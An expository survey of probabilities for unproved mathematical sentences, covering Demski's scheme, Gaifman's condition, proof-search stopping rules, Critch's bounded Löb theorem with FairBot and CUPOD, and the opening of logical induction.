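Hacking, Garber and Pettigrew loosened the laws of probability so that a reasoner could be unsure of a theorem, but their rules did not supply the starting probabilities. Other researchers have kept the laws and described the probabilities a reasoner would have after making every possible deduction from a theory. They then look for a program whose estimates approach those probabilities.

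### Weights on complete theories

A *complete extension* of a theory T is a consistent set of sentences that contains T's axioms and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. It therefore decides every sentence that T leaves undecided. Some complete extensions of PA contain Con(PA) and others contain its negation.

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Haim Gaifman was the first to formalize coherence for sentences, in 1964, following work by Jerzy Łoś in 1955. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem of T has probability 1 and, whenever T proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ. Assigning such probabilities is equivalent to dividing a total weight of 1 among the complete extensions of T. The probability of φ is the total weight of the extensions that contain it.

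Every complete extension contains all the theorems and no refutable sentences. An independent sentence is in some extensions but not others, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the weights. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 therefore shows that a sentence is independent, but a probability of 1 does not show that it is a theorem, because all the weight may lie on extensions that contain it.

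### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a way of choosing the weights in 2012. The idea is to build a complete extension at random:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the axioms and the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that the process ever keeps φ. A theorem can never contradict the other sentences, so the process will eventually keep it, and its probability is 1. For the same reason, once the process has kept A, it will eventually keep everything that A implies.

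Suppose T proves that A implies B but settles neither, and that the only sentences to draw are A, B and their negations, with equal chances. The process can go as follows:

| First sentence | What can follow | A and B | B without A | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| not-A | B or not-B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B | A or not-A | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| not-B | not-A | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

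A has a probability of 3/8 and B of 5/8, so B is more probable than A, as it should be.

In the full version, the process can draw any sentence first. If T does not prove φ, then not-φ is consistent with T and has some chance of being the first sentence kept, so φ has probability below 1. So in Demski's scheme, the sentences with probability 1 are exactly the theorems of T. But no computer can carry out step 2, because no algorithm can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent.

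### Estimates that settle without warning

Demski gives a program that approximates these probabilities by building one random list of sentences after another. It spends one unit of time looking for contradictions in the first list, two units in the second, and so on. Whenever it finds a contradiction, it removes the latest sentence. It stops each list when φ or not-φ has come up, and estimates the probability of φ as the share of lists that ended with φ. Any contradiction can be found in finite time, so the share of lists with undetected contradictions keeps shrinking, and the estimates converge to the right value.

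Consider three unrelated sentences, each as likely to come up as its negation. The first is a theorem, and the program needs a million units of time to find the contradiction in its negation. The second is refutable, and the program needs a billion units to find the contradiction in it. The third is independent.

| Lists so far | Theorem | Refutable sentence | Independent sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
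| 1 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 99.95% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 5% | 50% |
| In the limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

After a million lists, the program gives the same estimate for all three sentences, and after a billion its estimates still don't distinguish the refutable sentence from the independent one. Demski points out that if a proof is too long to find in the available time, his approximation treats the statement like an unprovable one, based on how well it fits the evidence and the logical connections found so far. That seems reasonable, but it means that a value below 1 indicates unprovability only in the limit, which no reasoner reaches.

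Logicians call probabilities of this kind *computable in the limit*. For each sentence, a program produces an endless series of estimates that converges to the right value, but its output never shows how close the current estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistics, where researchers also rely on results about infinitely large samples but usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. They argue that without such knowledge, a probability computable only in the limit is as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic cannot define.

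### Why no program can do better

Mercier and colleagues prove that, for PA, no other choice of weights allows estimates with a known margin of error.

Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities for all sentences to any desired accuracy. We could use it to build a complete extension of PA. We go through all sentences in order and add either each sentence or its negation to a list. To choose, we calculate the probability of the whole list with each addition, more and more accurately, until one is clearly above zero. At least one must be positive, because the two add up to the probability of the list before the addition, which was already positive.

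The finished list is consistent, since a contradictory part of it would have probability 0. It also contains every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem has probability 0. A computer could then list a complete and consistent theory containing PA, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

One-sided bounds are no easier to compute. A program that produced ever better lower bounds for every sentence would also produce upper bounds, because the probability of φ is 1 minus that of not-φ. No program can compute even very rough estimates. If a program's estimates were always within 0.49 of some coherent probabilities, every theorem would get at least 0.51 and every refutable sentence at most 0.49. The program would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which the argument from consistent guessing shows no program can do.

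Limit-computable probabilities do exist, and Mercier and colleagues construct some by a simpler method than Demski's. They go through all sentences in order and add each one unless PA and the earlier additions refute it. A program can approximate this by assuming no refutation exists until it finds one. The result is a single complete extension of PA, with probability 1 for the sentences in it and 0 for the rest. A reasoner with these probabilities is certain about everything, including independent sentences, so evidence can never change them. A weighted average of several extensions avoids this. For example, an extension that contains Con(PA) could get 70% of the weight and one that contains its negation 30%.

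### Learning general statements from examples

Anyone who trusts PA will find it odd to give a 30% probability to the claim that PA contains a contradiction. Demski's scheme also gives this false claim a positive probability, because PA does not refute it. More generally, Demski notes that in his scheme the probability of a general statement does not approach 1 as the reasoner sees more instances of it. The instances never contradict the claim that a counterexample exists somewhere.

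A condition in Gaifman's 1964 work prevents this. The probability of "every number has property F" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have it. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show what this condition contributes to learning.

Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 20% to the hypothesis that every ball in an endless numbered series is black. If Gaifman's condition holds, the probability that the first n balls are all black falls towards 20% as n grows. When that probability is 25%, seeing n black balls raises the probability of the hypothesis to 20/25, or 80%. When it is 20.2%, seeing them raises the hypothesis to 99%. If the condition fails, the probability that the first n balls are black might fall only to 30%, and the hypothesis will then never get above 20/30, or 67%, however many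 black balls the reasoner sees. The other 10% belongs to models in which the only white balls have "non-standard" numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones, so the reasoner will never see a white ball.

Hutter and colleagues consider models in which every exception to a general claim has a name. They prove that a reasoner can learn in this way every general statement that holds in some such model if and only if its probabilities satisfy Gaifman's condition and give every sentence true in some such model a probability above zero. They also prove that such probabilities exist. They list the sentences that have such a model, choose one model for each, and give the ith chosen model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

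The ordinary whole numbers are the only model of PA in which every number has a name. A program that could produce this list would therefore have to identify the true sentences of arithmetic.

### How Gaifman's condition turns probability into truth

The theorem of Mercier and colleagues about Gaifman's condition is that the only coherent probabilities over PA that satisfy it are 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. Their proof starts with search statements and adds one "for all" or "there is" at a time:

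- PA proves every true search statement, so these have probability 1. If a search statement is false, PA refutes each of its instances, so by Gaifman's condition it has probability 0.
- A no-counterexample statement is the negation of a search statement, so it has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
- The twin prime conjecture says that for every N there is a pair of primes larger than N that differ by 2. For each particular N this is a search statement, whose probability is already fixed at 1 or 0. If all of them are true, any finite number of them together have probability 1, and so does the conjecture. If one is false, the conjecture has probability 0.

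The same reasoning applies to sentences with any number of further alternations. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences of arithmetic, so no formula can define these probabilities. A program that approached them in the limit would give a formula defining them, so no such program exists.

A reasoner with these probabilities would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true but could not tell from them whether it is provable. Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, has probability 1, just as a theorem does.

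Gaifman and Marc Snir accepted this in a 1982 paper. Their probabilities give every arithmetical truth probability 1 and leave uncertainty only about added empirical predicates, such as "the nth ball is black". They knew that arithmetic could not define such probabilities, and proposed requiring a definition only for simple combinations of empirical statements, which determine all the other values. Mercier and colleagues reply that these statements contain hardly any arithmetic, although arithmetic was in the language so that scientists could express richer hypotheses. They also prove that Gaifman's condition follows from the other rules if every model under consideration contains only the ordinary whole numbers, so dropping it from the list of rules is not enough to avoid it.

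A weaker requirement than Gaifman's full condition leads to a similar problem. Will Sawin and Demski considered estimates that a program can compute and that converge to 1 for every true no-counterexample statement. They wrote up their result in July 2013 after a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if such estimates also have some plausible coherence properties, they must converge to arbitrarily low values for some short true statements of the same form as the twin prime conjecture.

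A self-referential sentence shows why. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "for every positive number, the program's estimates for D fall below it infinitely often". Suppose D were false. Then from some stage on, all the estimates for D would stay above some fixed positive number. The statement that they stay above that number from that stage on would be a true no-counterexample statement, so its estimates would converge to 1. But it implies that D is false, so by coherence the estimates for D would converge to 0, a contradiction. So D is true, and since its estimates converge, they converge to 0.

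The probabilities that Hutter and colleagues propose give every true sentence of arithmetic a positive value, so no program can approximate them, even in the limit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the estimates computable and coherent in the limit, but accept that a reasoner may never become certain of a true statement that no counterexample exists, however many cases it checks. This seems the smaller loss for a reasoner who cannot tell an independent statement from one not yet proved, because such a reasoner could not even approximate the probabilities that Hutter and colleagues propose.

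### Being sensible before the limit

Convergence to coherent probabilities guarantees very little about the estimates at any particular time. Suppose a slow program can print only one number. Until it finishes, a reasoner could be 100% sure that it will print 0 and also 100% sure that it will print 1. If the reasoner then corrects itself, its probabilities can still be coherent in the limit. A sensible reasoner would notice much earlier that the two claims can't both be true.

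At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano, Jeremy Hahn and others looked for probabilities that behave better at finite times. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes a mathematician who considers only a finite set of sentences, as in Gaifman's 2004 proposal. The group wanted probabilities that a computer could quickly approximate and update, that approached a coherent limit as the set grew, and that never became negligibly small without a logical reason. They also wanted a reasoner who learns that 90% of the sentences in a series are true to give each one a probability of about 90%, unless there is a logical reason not to.

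Demski's scheme fails this last test, as Christiano noticed. Suppose we add the axiom that exactly 90% of some 10¹⁰⁰ unrelated sentences are true. The random process keeps each sentence or its negation with equal chances until it has made 10⁹⁹ of them false, which happens after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences. It must then make all the rest true. The process tends to reach sentences with short descriptions first, so these have a probability of only about 50%, whereas every sentence would have a probability of 90% if the order were random. A reasoner with these probabilities would expect far more false sentences among those that happen to be easy to write down.

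Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities for the finite stock of sentences that maximize a quantity similar to entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. MIRI's announcement *New report* (June 2014) describes his full proposal as a tractable algorithm that relaxes the demand for logical consistency but can still draw useful inferences and learn from observations. Garrabrant and colleagues object that his proposal, like Hacking's conditions, leaves open what the probabilities should be before the reasoner has proved how the sentences are related.

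Updating on each proof as it arrives can also go wrong. Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 50% and then learns that A implies B₁, which seemed unrelated to A and also had a probability of 50%. This rules out the case where A is true and B₁ is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. If the reasoner learns that A also implies a similar sentence B₂, the probability falls to 1/5, and after ten such discoveries it is 1/1,025. But every B may be a theorem the reasoner has not yet proved. In that case the discoveries are no evidence against A, because any sentence implies a theorem.

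Implications from refutable sentences to A would push the probability back up in the same way. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this idea to argue that someone who chooses which proofs to present can keep such a reasoner's probabilities from ever settling.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, added a requirement for finite times. Suppose a computer can list an endless series of pairs of sentences, where the two sentences in each pair provably exclude each other. From some point in the series on, the reasoner's probabilities for each pair must add up to at most 1, or very nearly, even when the proofs are far too long for the reasoner to have found. The requirement also covers series in which each sentence provably implies the next.

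*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant of Demski's scheme that meets this requirement. It draws random programs instead of random sentences, and keeps everything a program prints if all of it is consistent with what has already been kept. One short program can print "Aₙ and Bₙ are not both true" for every n. Once that output has been kept, a truth table is enough to stop the process from keeping both Aₙ and Bₙ. The method is far too slow to use. At stage t, its computable approximation runs 2ᵗ random programs for 2ᵗ steps each, and the search for contradictions for each program can take as many steps as a tower of t twos. At stage 5, a single search may take 2^65,536 steps.

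Inductive coherence does not require a reasoner to learn frequencies. It would allow a probability of 50% for "the nth digit of π is a 7" for every n, as long as the other nine digits shared the remaining 50%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues had already found a way to identify sequences of sentences whose truth values look random and to learn the sentences' probabilities.

A later method by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor predicts the results of large computations from those of smaller ones. The main difficulty is that the reasoner may make any number of further predictions before it learns the result of an earlier one, so its mistakes can accumulate before it discovers the first. The method therefore judges forecasters on a small selection of their predictions, spaced far apart. Its predictions converge to the best possible ones, but the proven limits on how long this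 takes are very weak.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the method for each subproblem did not seem to help with the other. Inductive coherence concerns how the probabilities of related sentences fit together, and its method works by building consistent theories. Learning frequencies means treating a sentence as one of many similar ones, and its method works by comparing the records of different forecasters. In early 2016, nobody knew whether a single algorithm could solve both subproblems.

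## From 1995: When to stop searching and how to act without a proof

None of the methods available in early 2016 could help a mathematician decide whether to spend another month looking for a proof, because they gave good probabilities only in the long run. A mathematician with a deadline can get a rough probability now from ordinary probability theory. To do so, they treat "T proves φ" as an uncertain fact, as Garber did with implications, and estimate how likely the search so far was to miss a proof if one exists.

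### How a failed search changes the odds

Suppose 60 of 100 equally promising sentences have proofs in T, and a search through all proofs up to some length finds proofs of 30 of them. Of the 70 sentences left, 30 have longer proofs and 40 have none. A sentence that is still unproved therefore has a 30/70 chance, or about 43%, of being provable.

In general, let p be the probability before the search that a proof exists, and let S be the probability that an existing proof is longer than the search has reached. The chance that a proof exists and the search misses it is pS, and the chance that there is no proof to find is 1 − p. After a failed search, the probability that a proof exists is therefore

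pS/(pS + 1 − p).

In the example, p is 0.6 and S is 0.5. A failed search multiplies the odds of a proof by S, so here they fall from 3:2 to 3:4.

The hard part is choosing S. Suppose two reasoners start with p = 0.6 and agree that S is 0.5 once the search has covered proofs of up to a million symbols. One thinks S falls tenfold whenever the length limit grows tenfold, while the other thinks S halves only when the limit is squared.

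| Length limit in symbols | S, falling fast | Chance of a proof | S, falling slowly | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.5 | 43% | 0.5 | 43% |
| 10⁹ | 0.0005 | 0.07% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10¹² | 0.0000005 | 0.00007% | 0.25 | 27% |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Almost 0 | 0.125 | 16% |

The search would have to reach about 74 million symbols on the fast assumption, and more than 10⁴⁴⁵ on the slow one, before the chance of a proof fell below 1%. The reasoners cannot use logic to determine who is right about a given sentence. Since there is no computable bound on proof length, any computable rule for when S reaches zero is wrong for some theorems.

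No real program checks every proof of up to a million symbols, so in practice S must also include the chance that the search skipped a proof within its range.

One can measure S for a family of similar sentences. In *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, Zenil (2012) had a theorem prover test 161 short formulas against each of 607 small axiom systems. It proved or refuted all 97,727 combinations, 91% of them in one step and 99% within nine. The longest took 17 steps. Zenil proposes using such figures to set time limits for provers, but warns against extrapolating from small systems.

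The success rate did not fall steadily, which is a reason for caution. The ninth step settled 1,344 (64%) of the 2,102 cases that remained after eight, and a searcher who gave up after eight steps would have missed those answers. With a different prover and other random formulas, Zenil found proofs that averaged 13 steps and took up to 42. For the average to be that high, at least 12% of those proofs must have taken more than nine steps.

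### Belief in a theorem while the prover is running

A failed search for a counterexample can also make a theorem more likely to be true. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) studies a program that tests whether propositional premises imply a conclusion by looking for a counterexample. The program combines the premises with the negation of the conclusion and writes the result as clauses. A *path* picks one variable or negated variable from each clause. A path that never picks both a variable and its negation gives a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such path exists, the conclusion follows from the premises.

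The longer this program runs without finding a counterexample, the more probable the theorem becomes. If p is the initial probability that the theorem holds and F is the chance that the program would not yet have found a counterexample if one existed, the new probability is p/(p + F(1 − p)).

Horvitz and Klein generated 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three entries and therefore about 3.5 billion paths. Every path contained a clash in 30% of the problems, so they took p to be 0.3. In 20% of the others, the program had still not found a counterexample after covering 40% of the paths. If the search had found none by then, the probability that the theorem was true was 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68. The same amount of fruitless search is stronger evidence for the theorem when the search method is better. When the program first sorted the entries within each clause by a rule of thumb,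 only 8% of the counterexamples were still undiscovered at the same stage, and the probability was 0.84.

The problems used only four variables, so a truth table with 16 rows would have settled each one. The method also depends on knowing how much of the search is left. Horvitz and Klein note that in first-order logic the search space is hard to measure and can keep growing while the prover works. Goldbach's conjecture covers infinitely many even numbers, so no finite search can test a positive fraction of them.

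### Searching longer or acting now

Suppose a company could switch to a faster program that is correct only if a certain theorem holds. Switching gains 10 units if the theorem is true and loses 30 if it is false, while keeping the old program changes nothing. If the theorem has probability q, switching is worth 10q − 30(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 0.75. The company should therefore keep the old program at the experiment's figure of 0.68 and switch at its figure of 0.84.

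The company could also wait for the search to finish. At 0.68, waiting has a 68% chance of allowing a safe switch worth 10 units, so it is worth up to 6.8 units. At 0.84, the company would switch anyway, so waiting helps only by preventing a mistake, and a 16% chance of avoiding a loss of 30 units is worth about 5. Horvitz and Klein, like Pettigrew, recommend continuing the search as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

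They add that looking only one step ahead can make a reasoner stop too early. At the start, when the theorem has a probability of 0.3, checking a single path cannot change the company's decision. A counterexample would only confirm that it should keep the old program, and one more clash would leave the probability almost unchanged. But if the company plans to cover 40% of the paths with the sorting rule, it has a 36% chance of finding no counterexample, which would make switching worthwhile. This plan is worth about 1.3 units before subtracting the cost of the search.

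When a proof search has no known end, the decision to continue depends on the chance that the next stretch will succeed. If the two reasoners whose search has reached a million symbols extend it to a billion, the one who thinks S falls fast sees a 43% chance of finding a proof, and the other only 14%. After a long failed search, a reasoner who thinks S falls slowly therefore has more hope that a proof exists, but less reason to search a little further.

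### What the rarity of long halting times means

A result about halting times seems to offer a computable rule for when to stop. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Calude and Stay proved that for any N and k there is a computable time T such that an N-bit program still running at time T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. For k = 10, this is less than one in a thousand.

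The probability is over pairs of a program and a time. All N-bit programs are equally likely, and the times follow a computable distribution that Calude and Stay assume. The probabilities of all times add up to 1, so one can calculate a T beyond which they add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that a randomly drawn time is later than T and is also when the program halts is therefore below 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the program does.

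The theorem therefore does not limit the share of N-bit programs that halt after T. No computable T could do so for all N and k. There are 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so a share below 2⁻ᴺ would be zero, and running each program for T steps would then solve the halting problem. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) use the uncomputable busy beaver function to describe the share of halting programs that run for a very long time.

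Calude and Stay also prove a theorem that assumes no distribution. An N-bit program that is still running after 2²ᴺ steps, ignoring a constant factor, cannot halt at an *algorithmically random* time, which is a number with no description much shorter than its own digits. If the program halts at time t, then "the number of steps this program takes" is a short description of t. Most large numbers have no such description, so late halting times are rare among all numbers. This does not imply that few programs halt late, because many programs could halt at these rare times.

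Calude and Stay explain why their results would hardly help with individual conjectures. On one natural machine, a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long, which puts the threshold above 10²⁰⁹⁷ steps. The threshold also depends on the choice of machine. One could design a universal machine that tests the conjecture whenever its input is the single bit 1. The program would then be one bit long and its threshold tiny, but the conjecture would be no more likely to be true.

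A statement about "most" programs can also be true for reasons that do not apply to interesting ones. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) gives a fast algorithm that solves the halting problem for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left end. It works because almost all of them run off that end before they enter any state twice. A machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture has to reuse states for each new number, so the algorithm gives no answer for it. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a theorem about when to stop expecting machines to halt, and it does not assume any distribution of halting times.

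### Dividing effort between proof, refutation and independence

Suppose a reasoner considers a statement that no counterexample of some kind exists, and gives it a 60% probability of being provable, 30% of being refutable and 10% of being independent. Such a statement is true if it is independent, so this one has a 70% chance of being true. The reasoner then searches for a proof, with a 50% chance of finding one if it exists, and next for a counterexample, with the same chance of finding one if it exists. Both searches fail.

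| Stage | Provable | Refutable | Independent | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| After the failed search for a proof | 43% | 43% | 14% | 57% |
| After both failed searches | 55% | 27% | 18% | 73% |

After both searches, the statement is less likely to have a proof than at the start but more likely to be true.

Alternating between the two searches step by step takes at most about twice as long as running only the one that succeeds, and eventually settles every provable or refutable sentence. A reasoner with estimates like those above can do better by choosing the search most likely to succeed next. Suppose another month of work has a 10% chance of finding a proof if one exists, and a 30% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. The search for a proof then has a 5.5% chance of success next month, and the search for a counterexample about 8%.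 The reasoner should look for a counterexample first, although a proof is twice as likely to exist. After two more months without a counterexample, the search for a proof becomes the better choice.

A reasoner can also choose easier questions that bear on both possibilities. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician who looks for auxiliary questions whose answers would be informative, tries to answer them, and adjusts her beliefs. If a conjecture implies a lemma, refuting the lemma refutes the conjecture, and proving the lemma makes the conjecture more probable, just as passing a test did for the formula in Corfield's example.

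Whether it is worth searching separately for an independence proof depends on the kind of statement. A proof that a no-counterexample statement is independent of T would also prove the statement from stronger axioms, so one may as well search for a proof from those axioms directly. For a statement like the continuum hypothesis, each half of an independence proof is useful on its own. Gödel's model showed in 1938 that looking for a refutation in ZFC was pointless if ZFC is consistent, and Cohen showed the same for looking for a proof 25 years later.

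### FairBot and the bounded Löb theorem

Some programs have to act as soon as their search ends, whether or not it has succeeded. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. Two programs that cooperate get 2 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

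The *bounded FairBot* with limit k searches all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, treating "no proof found" as "will not cooperate". If the theory T in which it searches is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent does too. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided k is large enough to include the short proof that the program does so.

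When two copies of FairBot meet, both find a proof and cooperate if k is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

The reason is a bounded version of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* is that if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ. For Critch's version, let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then, for some number K, T proves that p(k) holds for every k above K.

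For FairBot, let p(k) be "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate", and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then, allowing for a few extra symbols, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. T can prove this from the source code, so the theorem applies.

To prove the theorem, Critch constructs a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent in T to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than the logarithm of k but much more slowly than f. The argument has three steps:

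1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can check that proof briefly and combine the result with ψ(k) to get a proof of p(k) of at most f(k) symbols. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) then holds.
2. T has now proved that if ψ(k) has a proof that short, p(k) holds. This is equivalent to ψ(k), so T has proved ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length.
3. Substituting a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has digits. The resulting proof of ψ(k) therefore has fewer than g(k) symbols once k is large enough, so p(k) holds.

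If k is too small for any such proof, both copies defect. The open problems in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) include finding the threshold for k and showing that a specific proof system satisfies one of the conditions of Critch's theorem.

Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so even an added comment in the code made them defect. Critch extends his result to different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and each allows for longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

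### When "no proof found" is the wrong answer

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare FairBot, which they call DUPOC, with a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. The table shows what happens when these programs' searches fail:

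| Program and opponent | Guess after the failed search | What the opponent does | Points for program and opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against a program that always defects | It will defect | Defects | 1 and 1 |
| FairBot against its copy, with k too small | It will defect | Defects | 1 and 1 |
| CUPOD with k = 10 against a program that always defects | It will cooperate | Defects | 0 and 3 |
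| FairBot against CUPOD with the same k | It will defect | Cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| CUPOD against FairBot with the same k | It will cooperate | Defects | 0 and 3 |

In the third match, the opponent's code obviously makes it defect, but a formal proof of this takes more than ten symbols. With a limit of a billion symbols, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. But a larger limit also makes two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The bounded Löb theorem applies to them with cooperation and defection swapped, so each finds a proof that the other will defect.

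FairBot's guess is safer because a mistake never leaves it with 0 points, but a wrong guess can still harm others. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot does not reward a cooperative program whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit. And when two copies of FairBot have too small a limit, their guesses are correct only because both act on them, and each gets 1 point instead of 2.

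How FairBot and CUPOD play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked the solution in Lean. They designed the system so that swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, yet CUPOD would defect, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

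This happens for every k, so both programs guess wrong however long they search. For each k, one can prove the sentence "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot" by writing out CUPOD's entire run, but every proof of it is longer than k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues also distinguish a failed search from a proof that the search fails. The system can prove that CUPOD's search fails by checking every string of up to k symbols. A few more lines would then prove that CUPOD cooperates. If the whole proof fitted within k symbols, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so every proof that CUPOD's search fails must be at least nearly k symbols long.

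FairBot and CUPOD respond only to whether they find a proof within the limit. Levine notes that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may instead need a degree of confidence in what the opponent will do before any proof is available.

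## 2016: How logical induction sets prices on unproved sentences

Levine points out that a program can use *logical induction* to form degrees of confidence and revise them while proofs are still coming in. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published the method in September 2016. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices and limits how much money anyone can make by trading at them. This single requirement covers both fitting the probabilities of related sentences together and learning frequencies, two subproblems that had needed separate methods earlier that year.

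### Theorems, prices and plausible worlds

The framework divides time into numbered days. Each "day" is a step of the calculation and may take a computer far more than 24 hours. A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a finite set Dₙ of sentences for each day n, and each set includes all the earlier ones. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to an official database.

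A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1. It is both the reasoner's probability for φ on that day and the price in dollars of a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The spreadsheet shows only what the reasoner has written down so far, which may be less than it could work out, just as most people could find out whether a long sum of ones is even but would have to stop and count.

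A *world* labels every sentence true or false. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes all of Dₙ true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not". A sentence that begins with "for every x" or "there is an x" counts as a single unit. A world can therefore be plausible on day n even if it makes a theorem of PA false, as long as truth tables reveal no conflict with Dₙ. Plausible worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible cases, but here a program determines which worlds remain. The worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly those consistent with PA.

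### Traders and the criterion

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that takes the prices up to and including day n and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The formula can use fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and a form of division that never divides by zero. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

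A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of "not not φ" costs 55 cents. In one strategy that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, the trader uses the price difference in dollars, 0.15, as the number of shares to trade. The trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payoffs cancel out and the trader keeps 2.25 cents.

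A trader's *net worth* in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true there. If it has sold shares it did not own, it owes $1 for each one whose sentence is true. Write Tᵢ for the trades of day i and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the trader's net worth in world W after day n. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n}

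has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* for a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

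### A theorem at 50 cents for ever

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The sentence enters the deductive process on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
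| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | +$500.00 |

The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If it had instead bought an independent sentence for 50 cents each day, the first nine days would have looked the same. But that sentence would always be false in some plausible worlds, so the trader's lowest possible net worth would keep falling by 50 cents a day, and it would not exploit the market.

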